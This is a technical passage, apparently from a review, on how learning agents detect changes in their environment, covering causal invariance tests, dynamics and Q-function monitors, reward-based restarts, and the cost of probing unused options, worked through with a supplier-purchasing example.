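They illustrate this with a hidden cause H that stops influencing X. This also shrinks the variance of X from 3 to 1, which an input monitor could detect. If the independent noise in X grows from variance 1 to 3 at the same moment, the variance of X stays at 3 and this clue disappears. All the variables are normal with mean zero, H has variance 2, and the noise in Y has variance 1.

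| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for X | X = H + noise | X = noise |
| Equation for Y | Y = X + H + noise | Y = X + H + noise |
| Variance of X | 3 | 3 |
| Coefficient of X when predicting Y | 5/3 | 1 |
| Variance of Y | 10 | 6 |

The coefficient is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. It is (3 + 2)/3 before the change, because X also carries information about H, and 3/3 afterwards. The subset {X} fails because this coefficient changes, and the empty subset fails because the variance of Y falls. This is therefore a causal change point, even though X looks exactly as before and the mechanism for Y hasn't changed.

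The alarm is useful to an agent that only observes X, because keeping the old coefficient gives a mean squared error of 4.33 when 3 is possible. That agent should update its predictions, but an agent that sets X itself has nothing to update, because raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 both before and after the change.

In the previous section, traffic jams led CD-NOD to report a change at A when only the factory's own rules had changed. They could cause a false alarm in invariant causal prediction too. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, like Huang, Peters and Pfister, treats hidden causes as a basic difficulty for invariance tests.

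Choosing actions at random breaks the link between a hidden cause and the action. *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) studies how to choose interventions that reveal a change quickly.

### When the search loses power and when it helps

The purchasing agent doesn't need the subset search in the ordinary case. Suppose every input comes before the outcome and no hidden cause links them. Then Y = f(X, U), where the noise U is independent of X, and

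P(Y ≤ y | X = x) = P(f(x, U) ≤ y)

The right side depends only on the rule f and the distribution of U, which together make up the mechanism. U includes unrecorded causes that are independent of the inputs, such as staffing when there are no staffing reports. So if the distribution of Y given all the inputs changes, the mechanism has changed. A plain test for a change in this distribution already distinguishes a change in the mechanism from a change in the inputs.

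The search includes the full set of inputs, so the combined test raises an alarm only when the plain test does too. The search therefore cannot add power. The agent also can't make up the lost power by relaxing the thresholds. If the full set were the only invariant one and the other tests were sure to reject, the combined test would already raise false alarms exactly as often as the plain one, so looser thresholds would raise its false alarm rate above the plain test's.

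Even for the drop, which the search does detect, detection takes longer. With equal numbers of urgent and routine orders, a test that conditions on order type needs about 100 orders from each period for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The combined test must also reject invariance for the empty set, where the on-time rate falls only from 65% to 50%, so it needs about 170 orders from each period. At 20 orders a day, the search adds about three and a half days to the delay.

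The search helps when the inputs include effects of the outcome. Suppose the agent uses complaints from workers on the factory floor to predict which orders were late, before the official results arrive. The workers complain only about urgent orders. At first they complain about 50% of the late urgent orders and, because of damaged parts, 10% of the on-time ones. Then they adopt a new rule and complain about 90% of the late urgent orders and none of the on-time ones.

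A still delivers 80% of urgent orders on time, and the floor still complains about 18% of them (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 before the change, 0.2 × 0.9 after), so the inputs look the same as before. But among urgent orders with a complaint, the share that came on time falls from 44% to zero, so a plain test given all the inputs wrongly signals a change in deliveries. The subset search correctly finds no change in A's deliveries, because the on-time rate given order type alone is the same. The agent still has to relearn what a complaint means.

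An agent that knew complaints come after deliveries could leave complaints out and test whether the distribution of deliveries given order type has changed. Timestamps often show which came first. Searching for an invariant subset of inputs is most useful when they don't, for example in medical records where nobody knows whether a symptom came before or after the disease. The search can also help when an input shares a hidden cause with the outcome but doesn't affect it. A subset without that input may still be invariant, which would indicate that the outcome's mechanism hasn't changed.

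### Policies whose rewards stay the same

So far the outcome has depended on whatever actions the agent happened to take. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) account for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. For each subset of inputs, they ask whether the reward's distribution given that subset would be the same in every setting if the agent chose its actions using only those inputs.

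The logged data usually come from a different policy, so they resample it. Each record gets the weight

probability of the action under the test policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose the agent sent 90% of orders to A and 10% to B, and the test policy chooses each supplier half the time. An order sent to A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and one sent to B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The method then tests the resampled rewards for invariance, finds the best policy for each subset that passes, and keeps the best of these. If no subset passes, it returns no policy, which a monitor could treat as an alarm. Reweighting adds no data about actions the old policy never took, so the method still can't detect the change to the unused supplier.

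The method assumes that the rule for rewards is the same in every setting, and that only the observed and hidden causes change. Even so, the best action for a given input can reverse while the inputs look the same. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the first action earns U and the second earns −U, where U is hidden. The agent observes X, which is U plus noise in the first setting and −U plus noise in the second. If U and the noise are independent and both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, X has the same distribution in both settings. An agent trained in the first setting takes the first action when X is positive and the second when it is negative. This policy earns an average of 0.56 in the first setting and loses an average of 0.56 in the second.

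The method would reject X and choose a policy that ignores it, which earns 0 in both settings. This is a sensible precaution before deployment, but the method would fail as a monitor. The empty set would still be invariant, so the method would raise no alarm while the current policy lost money. The agent would do better to track the rewards of its current policy.

Saengkyongam and colleagues also suggest testing each action separately, so that a rise in one action's reward can't cancel a fall in another's. This doesn't help with the swap, because its two changes cancel within a single action, ordering from A.

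Researchers tested the method on records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies from person to person. The settings were groups of patients that stood in for continents. The invariant policies did about as well as ordinary ones. They did better in most settings only after the researchers hid two genetic factors and added an artificial input whose link to those factors varied between settings. This supports the theory, but it isn't evidence that such shifts are common in practice.

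For an agent choosing between actions, it may be enough that the difference between their rewards stays the same. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, call this effect-invariance. It holds when the expected reward splits into two parts:

E[Y | x, a] = ψ(x, a) + ν(x, e)

Under effect-invariance, one part of the reward depends on the action a but not on the setting e, and the other depends on the setting but not on the action. In a simulated example where the setting shifted all rewards directly, tests rejected full invariance (p = 0.01) but not effect-invariance (p = 0.64).

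Suppose a road closure lowers every on-time rate by 10 percentage points. The table compares how the closure and the three earlier changes affect A's advantage over B.

| | A's advantage, urgent | A's advantage, routine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Road closure | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Drop | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Swap | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.15 |
| Unused supplier | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.025 |

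After the closure, the agent earns less but should still order everything from A, so a test of effect-invariance rightly gives it no reason to switch. After the swap, the advantage for each order type has changed but the average advantage has not. A search for any effect-invariant subset would therefore accept the empty set and miss the swap again, whereas a test that conditions on order type would detect it.

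Effect-invariance is still stricter than the agent needs. If B's urgent rate rose to 0.7, A's advantage would halve but A would remain the better choice. Saengkyongam and colleagues mention a looser condition that requires only that the best action stay the same, but it doesn't support their guarantees for new settings.

Their tests also require data from a policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen and doesn't adapt to earlier results. An agent that learns as it goes breaks the second condition. The purchasing agent breaks the first because it never orders from B, so it can't estimate any of the differences in the table.

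## How can changed dynamics be read from an agent's own trajectories?

An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its states, actions and rewards. The agent's own choices shape this record, so a change in it may come from the world or from the agent. Many agents keep learning after deployment, so their behavior may change at any time.

### Has the world changed, or the agent?

Suppose the purchasing agent has been splitting its urgent orders evenly between A and B, so that 70% arrive on time. The table shows two things that could happen next.

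| What happens | On-time share of urgent orders |
|---|---|
| The agent moves all urgent orders to B, and both suppliers work as before | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 falls to 0.60 |
| A's rate falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and the agent moves all urgent orders to A | 0.70 stays at 0.70 |

A monitor that tests whether delivery depends on time given order type alone would raise a false alarm in the first case and miss a real decline in the second. Adding the supplier to the test corrects both errors, because each supplier's rate is unchanged in the first case and A's rate has fallen in the second. A test for an agent must therefore hold the action fixed as well as the state.

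Even this can fail if an unrecorded factor influences both the action and its result. Suppose a clerk sometimes overrides the agent and gives B the orders for awkward parts, which any supplier would deliver late. If the clerk starts doing this more often, B's on-time rate will fall even though B itself hasn't changed.

### When a prediction prevents its own outcome

Decisions can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge the system. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in hospitals. A sepsis alert, for example, prompts doctors to give antibiotics sooner, so some of the patients it flags never develop the septic shock it predicted.

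Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of a complication for 100 patients and a 40% risk for another 100, and both figures are right for untreated patients. If doctors treat nobody, 50 patients have the complication. If they treat 80 of the high-risk patients and treatment halves the risk, 34 do, and the model seems to overestimate risk.

Leaving out the treated patients doesn't fully solve this. The overall complication rate among the untreated falls from 25% to 15%, because most of the high-risk patients have left the sample. But the rate is still 10% for patients with low predicted risk and 40% for those with high predicted risk, so Feng and colleagues monitor untreated patients' outcomes given their predicted risk.

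This provably works under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have fared without treatment. That fails if doctors act on symptoms the model doesn't use. The other allows such judgement as long as the bias it causes stays constant. For example, if doctors always treat the sickest-looking patients, perhaps only 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the complication. If the true risk rose from 40% to 50% and the bias stayed the same, the rate among untreated patients would rise from 30% to 40%, and the monitor would correctly measure a 10-point increase.

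The bias may not stay constant, because doctors' trust in the software can change with experience. If they came to rely on the prediction alone, the rate among those untreated patients would rise from 30% to 40% with no change in the patients. Greater trust also leaves fewer untreated high-risk patients to learn from, which slows detection.

Feng and colleagues applied their monitor to a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. The monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the calculator was left unchanged, but a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. The purchasing agent would need similar care if the factory called A about every order the agent expected to be late.

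### Monitoring the dynamics

The most direct way to monitor an agent's world is to learn a model of its dynamics and check whether the predictions start to go wrong. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) does this with a method called MBCD. A group of neural networks predicts the mean and spread of the next state and reward from the current state and action. MBCD then compares this model with models of any earlier conditions, using a cumulative sum (CUSUM) for each, and switches back to an old model if that one fits better.

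To recognise conditions it has never met, MBCD also compares the current model with an imaginary one whose mean lies δ standard deviations from what actually happened. For a single predicted quantity, each step adds

(e² − δ²) / 2

to the CUSUM, where e is the current model's prediction error in standard deviations. Alegre and colleagues give 100 as an example of the alarm threshold. Take δ = 2. While the model is right, e² averages 1 and the sum tends to fall. If a change moves the true mean by five standard deviations, e² averages 26, each step adds 11, and the alarm comes after about nine steps. If the mean moves by only one standard deviation, e² averages 2 and the sum still tends to fall, so MBCD will almost certainly never detect the change.

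Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on a simulated running robot by introducing a headwind, faulty joints and new target speeds. They report that MBCD's statistics crossed the threshold only a few steps after a change. When conditions changed every 25 steps, a trained MBCD agent received almost as much reward as one told of each change immediately.

However, MBCD never created a separate model for the headwind. The wind hardly altered the robot's movements, so MBCD classified it as normal conditions, and the robot lost little reward by using the same policy. That small loss was partly luck, because MBCD measures a change against the noise in its predictions rather than by its effect on reward. It could therefore miss a small change that affects reward or flag a large one that doesn't.

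Because the model takes the action as an input, a new policy doesn't trigger an alarm merely by choosing different actions. The policy may still cause a false alarm if it leads the agent into unfamiliar states where predictions are poor. To guard against this, MBCD widens the predicted spread where its networks disagree and starts testing only after a warm-up period.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) runs a change detector directly on triples of state, reward and next state, without fitting a model. The triples omit the action, so a change in the agent's policy can raise an alarm even when the dynamics stay the same. This is a real risk here because the agent collects the triples while it is still learning.

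In one experiment, the world changed after 1,000 of 2,000 steps, and the method's average estimate of when this happened was between steps 987 and 1,001 for all three ways of choosing actions. Because an estimate can fall before the change itself, these figures show how well the method dates a change in hindsight, not how soon it would raise an alarm. In random worlds with five states and five actions, the method found 75% of the real changes, and every change it reported was within 100 steps of a real one. In worlds with eight or 12 of each, it found all the changes. A rival method found 80% in the smallest worlds but none in the larger ones, where its fixed thresholds no longer suited the data.

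Detecting changes also increased reward. An agent that started a new set of estimates after each detected change received an average reward of 366, compared with 287 for ordinary Q-learning, which kept updating the old estimates. But Padakandla and colleagues gave their agent the order in which the worlds would appear, information a deployed agent wouldn't have.

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) uses even less of the trajectory. It treats the sequence of visited states as a string of letters and measures how much editing it takes to turn one string into another. The Levenshtein distance, for example, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed.

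Their first test was a maze of 25 squares in which each move goes the intended way 80% of the time. They altered the transition probabilities at four levels of noise and compared 1,000 paths at each level with the ideal path. They repeated this for a fixed policy and a partly random one, making eight comparisons. Three of the ten measures detected all eight changes, and the weakest detected five. No measure raised a false alarm in ten tests without a change, but this is weak evidence, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 60% chance of raising none in ten tries.

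The distance also did not reliably indicate how large the change was. Under the fixed policy, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 with no noise, 2.19 at the second noise level and 3.05 at the third.

Lee and Shim's second test used CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, and raised gravity in seven small steps. Two measures detected every step. However, Lee and Shim trained a new agent at each level of gravity, so the trajectories may have differed because of the new policy as well as the new gravity. Keeping one trained agent throughout would have separated the two effects.

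A sequence of states contains no rewards, so it can't reveal a change when only the reward rule changes and the policy stays fixed. The purchasing agent's sequence contains only the stream of orders, so edit distances would miss the drop, as would any input-only monitor.

### Monitoring the best decision

An agent only needs to detect changes that affect what it should do. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to detecting only these by testing whether the optimal Q-function has changed. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. A reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its value, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q, so if Q hasn't changed, the best policy hasn't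 either.

For each possible date of change u between the start T₀ and the end T of the data, they estimate Q once from the data before u and once from the data after it. Their first statistic is

TS = max over u of { √[(u − T₀)(T − u)] / (T − T₀) × average of |Q_before(s, a) − Q_after(s, a)| }

The average covers all the states and actions in the record. It is multiplied by a weight, which is 0.5 for a date in the middle of the data and 0.3 for one a tenth of the way from either end, where one of the two estimates uses little data. Two other versions replace the average with the largest difference for any state and action, and one of them first divides each difference by its standard error. Li and colleagues set the threshold by simulating how large the statistic would get from estimation error alone. They then apply the test to longer and longer stretches of recent data until it finds a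 change.

In simulations with 25 or 100 people over 100 time points, all three versions of the test kept false alarms under control and detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones. In a second simulation, with a change at time 25, the test raised too many false alarms on data that began exactly at the change, because the first few states still reflected the old dynamics. Most estimates of the change time were near 30, about five time points late.

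Li and colleagues then analysed the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which a phone app sent activity suggestions to newly qualified doctors. Each week, each doctor had a one-in-four chance of being sent suggestions. The reward was the doctor's average daily step count. Such messages may lose their effect or become annoying as people get used to them, so the best policy could change during the study.

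The test used the first 22 of 26 weeks and gave a different result for each of three specialties. Among 141 doctors in emergency medicine, it found a change about six weeks before the end of the 22 weeks. A policy learned only from data after that change would have led to an estimated 129 to 168 more steps a day than one learned from all 22 weeks, depending on γ. Among 125 doctors in family practice, the test found no change.

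The 211 doctors in paediatrics seem to have gone through at least two changes, with the second largely undoing the first. For this group, the policy learned only from recent data did worse by 42 to 112 steps a day, because the older data it left out had become relevant again. All these step counts are estimates from the last four weeks of records, not results from a new trial, but the paediatric case is still a good reason to keep old data after an alarm rather than delete it every time.

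A constant Q guarantees a constant best policy, but the test can also react to changes that don't affect the best decision. Suppose the purchasing agent knows both suppliers' rates and γ is 0.9. All future orders together are then worth 0.9/0.1 = 9 times the best policy's average on-time rate. If a road closure lowers every rate by 0.1, every value of Q falls by 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1. If three quarters of orders become urgent, every value of Q rises by 9 × 0.075 = 0.675. In both cases, A is still the best choice for every order.

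Q also doesn't show where the fault is. After the drop, the value of sending a routine order to A falls by 0.9 because the agent's future urgent orders will do worse, even though A handles routine orders exactly as before.

Estimating Q also requires enough data on every action. The app's random messages provided this, but the purchasing agent's records contain nothing about B.

### Monitoring returns

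An agent can also detect change from its rewards alone, without a model of the world. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, use rewards to decide when an agent should start learning afresh. Their method, MASTER, runs on top of an existing learning algorithm. That algorithm must estimate the best possible average reward, and the estimate must almost never be too low while the world is stable. The rewards the algorithm actually earns must also approach the estimate at a known rate.

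MASTER restarts the algorithm if either of two tests fails. The shortfall test fails when rewards have been further below the estimates than the known rate allows, which suggests something has got worse. The surplus test fails when a recently started copy of the algorithm earns clearly more than the lowest estimate so far, which suggests something has got better.

A learner that has run for a long time rarely tries options that used to do badly, so MASTER starts new copies at random times and runs them for various lengths of time. A new copy could discover that B had improved, but only by ordering from B.

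Wei and Luo prove that the reward MASTER loses over T steps with L stable periods grows no faster than √(LT), apart from logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a better rate, and MASTER doesn't require L as an input.

The constants and logarithms left out of that rate turn out to matter enormously. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, point out that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can ever measure a gap larger than 1. The threshold for the surplus test is at least

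54 (log₂T + 1) ln T / √T

and this stays above 1 until T reaches 1.24 billion steps. Gerogiannis and colleagues give that figure for both tests. The shortfall test has 18 in place of 54, though, so by the same arithmetic it could fail after about 80 million steps. At 20 orders a day, that would take the purchasing agent about 11,000 years.

Wei and Luo's theorem is correct, but for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, its upper bound on lost reward is higher than the most any agent could lose. Over runs of this length, their algorithm, MASTER, behaves much like one that restarts at random. In simulations of simple choice problems with abrupt changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that agents using standard change detectors consistently did better than MASTER.

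A simple CUSUM on the purchasing agent's rewards would detect the drop within weeks. It would also raise an alarm if three quarters of orders became routine, because the on-time share would fall from 65% to 57.5% even though neither supplier had changed.

### Which changes raise an alarm?

The table compares the three approaches for an agent that starts by sending every order to supplier A. The entries apply when data is plentiful and thresholds are sensitive. The dynamics monitor predicts deliveries from order type and supplier. The Q-function test covers only the actions in the record.

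| Change | Dynamics | Q-function | Average reward | Should the agent switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Yes |
| Swap | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Yes |
| Unused supplier | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Yes |
| Road closure | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No |
| Three quarters of orders become urgent | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No |
| The agent starts sending half its orders to B | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No |

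The dynamics monitor raises the fewest needless alarms here and catches everything the other two catch. It would do worse if many of the dynamics it modelled didn't affect reward, for example if a robot's camera also recorded passing traffic. The Q-function test would ignore traffic that didn't affect the robot's rewards.

After the dynamics monitor raises an alarm, the agent still has to decide whether to switch suppliers, and its own records may not be enough to settle this. When the road closes, the agent learns that A's rates have fallen to 0.7 for urgent orders and 0.4 for routine ones. If B's rates have fallen too, A is still better for both, but otherwise B is now just as good for routine orders. The agent can't tell which is true from a trajectory that contains only orders to A.

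## When must an agent act in order to notice a change?

An agent must act to notice a change that affects only options its current policy never tries. While every order goes to supplier A, the purchasing agent's records look the same whether supplier B delivers 60% or 95% of urgent orders on time. To find out, the agent has to send B some orders, and those orders will do worse than usual if B hasn't improved.

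### What makes a change dormant

Write a trajectory of length T as s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_T, a_T, r_T. A change is dormant under policy π if every trajectory, of any length, is exactly as probable after the change as before it:

P_new(trajectory | π) = P_old(trajectory | π)

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, apply this definition to robot movement. Suppose a fault leaves one motor with 35% of its strength, so it responds as if each command were multiplied by 0.35. If the current task never uses that motor, every command to it is zero, so the robot moves exactly as before. But it may fail at a later task that needs the motor.

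The proof about input-only monitors therefore extends to the whole trajectory. Any number that a passive detector computes from the trajectory has the same distribution before and after the change, so even a detector that sees every action and outcome does no better than an alarm that goes off at random.

If the agent records complete states, a change is dormant exactly when the old and new rules agree for every state-action pair that occurs under the agent's policy. Dormancy therefore depends on the policy as well as the change. The rise in B's rate is dormant for an agent that always uses A, but an agent that split its orders between A and B would soon detect it.

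### How quickly evidence accumulates

Many changes are nearly dormant, because the policy tries the affected action only occasionally. To see how much evidence such a policy collects, take the logarithm of the ratio P_new/P_old for a whole trajectory. The agent follows the same policy in both worlds, so the policy's probabilities cancel and only the world's behaviour remains. The average evidence per step is then

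I(π) = Σ d(s, a) × D(s, a)

The sum is over all states and actions, where d(s, a) is the policy's occupancy after the change and D(s, a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new results from the old ones, which measures how much a single try reveals. If d(s, a) is zero, the product d(s, a)D(s, a) is zero, however large the divergence.

*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) uses this rate to extend the CUSUM delay bound to agents. The delay is about ln(γ)/I(π) steps, where γ is the average number of steps between false alarms. The drop in A's urgent rate has a divergence of 0.223, and urgent orders to A make up half of all orders, so I(π) is 0.11 per order. For the unused supplier, I(π) is zero and the delay is infinite.

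### What it costs to monitor the unused supplier

When B's on-time rate for urgent orders rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the divergence is

D = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.6) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4) = 0.333

Each urgent order to B is therefore more informative than an urgent order to A was after the drop. If the agent accepts one false alarm per 10,000 probes, it needs about 28 probes (9.21/0.333) to detect the change. How long that takes depends on how many of its ten daily urgent orders it sends to B.

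| Urgent orders sent to B | Days to place 28 probes | Days including the 20-day wait | On-time orders lost per year if B stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | 0 |
| 2% | 138 | 158 | 15 |
| 10% | 28 | 48 | 73 |

The last column follows from the number of on-time deliveries lost per probe. While B is unchanged, an urgent order has a 0.6 chance of arriving on time from B and a 0.8 chance from A, so each probe loses 0.2 on-time deliveries on average.

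An agent that misses the improvement also loses about 1.5 on-time orders a day. Suppose B improves once in T days and the agent makes p probes a day. Probing loses at most 0.2pT orders, and the 28/p days of delay lose about 42/p. The total loss is smallest, at about 5.8√T, when p is √(210/T). Over 1,000 days, that is roughly one probe every two days and a total loss of 183 on-time orders. The 20-day wait loses another 30 at any rate of probing.

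The agent has to keep probing after it switches suppliers. If it sends all urgent orders to B, a recovery or decline in A's handling of them would not show up in the agent's inputs.

Probing takes longer when there are more unused suppliers. With ten of them and one probe a day, the agent would need about 280 days to place 28 orders with each. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (2021) compares searching for a small change among many possible places to finding a needle in a haystack.

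### A lower bound for every policy

The square root of T in that calculation applies beyond the suppliers. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that no policy can avoid it. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards. Regret is the reward an agent loses, on average, compared with one that always knows the best option.

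They compare a stable world with one in which a poor option becomes the best for a limited period, at a time the agent can't predict. Over T rounds,

regret in the changed world ≥ C × T / (regret in the stable world)

The constant C depends on the differences in reward and on how much each try reveals. The bound applies when the agent tries the poor option more than a handful of times but in only a limited share of rounds. It holds because an agent with low regret in the stable world rarely tries the poor option, so some long period within the T rounds must contain too little evidence to reveal the change.

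Multiplying both sides by the stable regret shows that the larger of the two regrets is at least √(CT), so they can't both be small. For example, UCB, a standard learner, chooses the option with the highest plausible reward given its results so far. Its regret grows only as ln T in a stable world, so in some changed world it must grow at least as fast as T/ln T, which is almost the worst possible rate.

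The bound applies to the worst timing, and some changes are easier to detect. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, one option's success rate rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000, while the best alternative stayed at 0.5. UCB reacted quickly to the rise because it had tried the option so rarely that its estimate was still very uncertain. After the fall, UCB took much longer to return to the alternative.

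Two versions of UCB that gradually forget old results adapted faster. Forgetting makes the agent uncertain again about options it has neglected, so it tries them. The best rate of forgetting depends on how often the world changes, which the agent may not know.

An agent can avoid the bound if every change that matters shows up during normal operation. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a controller that, when well tuned, leaves only unavoidable noise in a system's output. The changes the paper considers push the output above that noise level, so the controller can detect them without probing. In the factory example, an improvement in B produces no such signal.

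### Probing more when something looks wrong

An agent can save money by probing mainly when it has some reason to suspect a change. Banerjee and colleagues propose a rule with two thresholds on the evidence for a change. Below the lower threshold, the agent follows its usual policy. Between the two, it takes the actions that would reveal the most about the change. Above the upper threshold, it switches to the best policy for the new conditions.

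The two-threshold rule was tested on a simulated store that decides how much stock to order. At some point, the pattern of customer demand changes. Large orders reveal more about demand, because an empty shelf shows only that customers wanted at least what was there. In one version, the usual policy collected 2.56 units of evidence per step, while the most informative policy collected 8.45. The average cost was 4,057 when the store knew the date of the change, 4,579 with the two-threshold rule, and 4,980 with passive detection. Experimenting constantly by ordering at random cost 16,489, far more than detecting the change slowly.

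The rule requires a good description of the new conditions in advance. Its response to a dormant change depends on how it adds up the evidence. The measures that Banerjee and colleagues used in their tests keep growing even when the results are uninformative, so they would eventually trigger some probing. A CUSUM would stay below the lower threshold, so the agent would first need a small amount of routine probing.

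For example, the purchasing agent could send 2% of urgent orders to B and wait for seven in a row to arrive on time. It would then send B the next 30 urgent orders and switch for good if at least 25 came on time. After B's improvement, this would take about 86 days on average, compared with 158 if the agent only kept probing at a steady 2%. If B hadn't improved, a run of seven would occur by luck about once in 434 days and lead to six more late orders. The agent would wrongly switch to B after only 0.6% of these 30-order trials. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (2023) makes the general point that the choice of actions and the alarm rule have to be designed together.

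### DARLING

An agent that doesn't know what might change can probe everything on a schedule. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, add such a schedule to any learning algorithm designed for a stable world. It divides time into episodes, each with a fixed number of steps, and works as follows:

1. In most episodes, the learner acts and updates itself as usual.
2. At regular intervals, DARLING takes over for one probing episode and chooses every action at random, with equal probabilities.
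3. It adds the results to separate histories for each state, action and step. One history records rewards, and others record how often each next state follows. The learner never receives these results.
4. After each addition, it tries every way of cutting the history into an older and a newer part, and raises an alarm if the two averages differ too much.
5. At the end of an episode with an alarm, it resets the learner, empties all the histories and makes future probes somewhat more frequent.

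The guarantee covers problems with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N abrupt changes in T episodes. With a good enough learner, regret grows no faster than √(SAH³NT), apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. DARLING doesn't need to know how many changes will occur or when. However, random actions must have some minimum chance of reaching every state at every step, and changes must be far enough apart for the agent to collect enough probes before and after each one.

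The paper also reports an error in Wei and Luo's proof for MASTER, the method that restarts a learner when its rewards differ too much from its estimates. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of certain random choices, but assumes those probabilities stay the same. Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no way to repair the proof, so MASTER's guarantee currently has no valid proof.

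In experiments with 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more reward than the algorithms it was compared with in all ten simulated environments, although nearly all of the experiments violated the theorem's assumptions. In the fastest-changing runs, the world changed about once every 76 episodes, but with 10,000 combinations of state, action and step, the theorem's schedule would initially probe in only about one episode in 520. DARLING must have missed most of those changes, so some of its advantage probably came from the learner it used rather than from detection.

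The schedule is also far too sparse for the suppliers. If each order is a one-step episode, there are four combinations of order type and supplier, and the probing frequency starts at 1/(√T ln²T). Over ten years, or 73,000 orders, the agent would probe about once every 34,000 orders. That makes three probes, some of which might go to A. The theorem is still valid, but its condition on the spacing of changes isn't met here, so the operator would do better to set the rate from the costs of probing and delay.

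An agent can also vary how often it probes. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) points out that the loss from probing at a constant rate grows in proportion to that rate, and that choosing the rate well requires knowing the number of changes. It proposes probing often just after each alarm, then less and less.

In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of options that need probing. If an agent picks three items at a time from 12 and observes each item's result, four probes cover all the items. If it observes only the total for each three, those four probes can miss a change, because a rise in one item can cancel a fall in another. For a problem with eight items, they therefore chose eight sets of three so that any change would alter at least one total. They also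 found that learning which options to probe gave shorter delays than probing them in turn.

### Matched pulses

When there is time for only a few probes, choosing them well matters more. Nguyen and Huynh consider a robot that may have lost strength in a motor it isn't using and will soon receive a new task. It has to find the fault, adapt to it and decide whether it can safely attempt the task. Their method has five steps:

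1. For each motor, simulate the robot's response to a short test command, or pulse, once with a healthy motor and once with a weakened one. The difference between the two responses is the fault's signature.
2. Send a real pulse, subtract the predicted healthy response and measure how closely what remains matches the signature. This gives a score.
3. Put the score into one of five bins. Earlier tests with known faults show how often each fault produces each bin, so the robot can update its probabilities for where the fault is.
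4. Choose the next pulse by how much it should reduce the expected loss from a wrong diagnosis, divided by its cost. Motors that matter more for likely future tasks count for more.
5. If the bin suggests a fault, use the exact score to estimate how much strength the motor has left. Otherwise, ignore the exact score, so that noise from a healthy motor doesn't look like damage.

After an alarm, the robot can make up to two more test movements to improve its estimate. It then multiplies its motor commands by E[G]/E[G²], where G is the motor's uncertain remaining strength, as a fraction of full strength. If it were sure G was 0.35, it would multiply by 2.9. If it thought G was equally likely to be 0.35 or 1, it would multiply by only 1.2, since a larger correction would badly overdrive a healthy motor.

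Finally, the robot predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its return on the new task, and calculates a cautious estimate, μ − 3σ. If this is at least 0.85, where 1 means perfect tracking of the intended movement, it uses the adapted policy. Otherwise it uses a fallback. If the predictions are well calibrated, the true return should be below the cautious estimate at most 10% of the time.

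Nguyen and Huynh tested the method on six simulated robots, with 250 trials for each. In about four fifths of the trials, one unused motor fell to 35% of its strength. The robot could send one pulse every five rounds, so it had three to seven chances to do so between the fault and the new task. They set the alarm threshold to give a 5% chance of a false alarm over a whole trial.

| Robot | Motors that might fail | Detected, random pulses | Detected, matched pulses | Detected, best other method |
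|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 88.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 75.0% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 16.5% | 24.0% |

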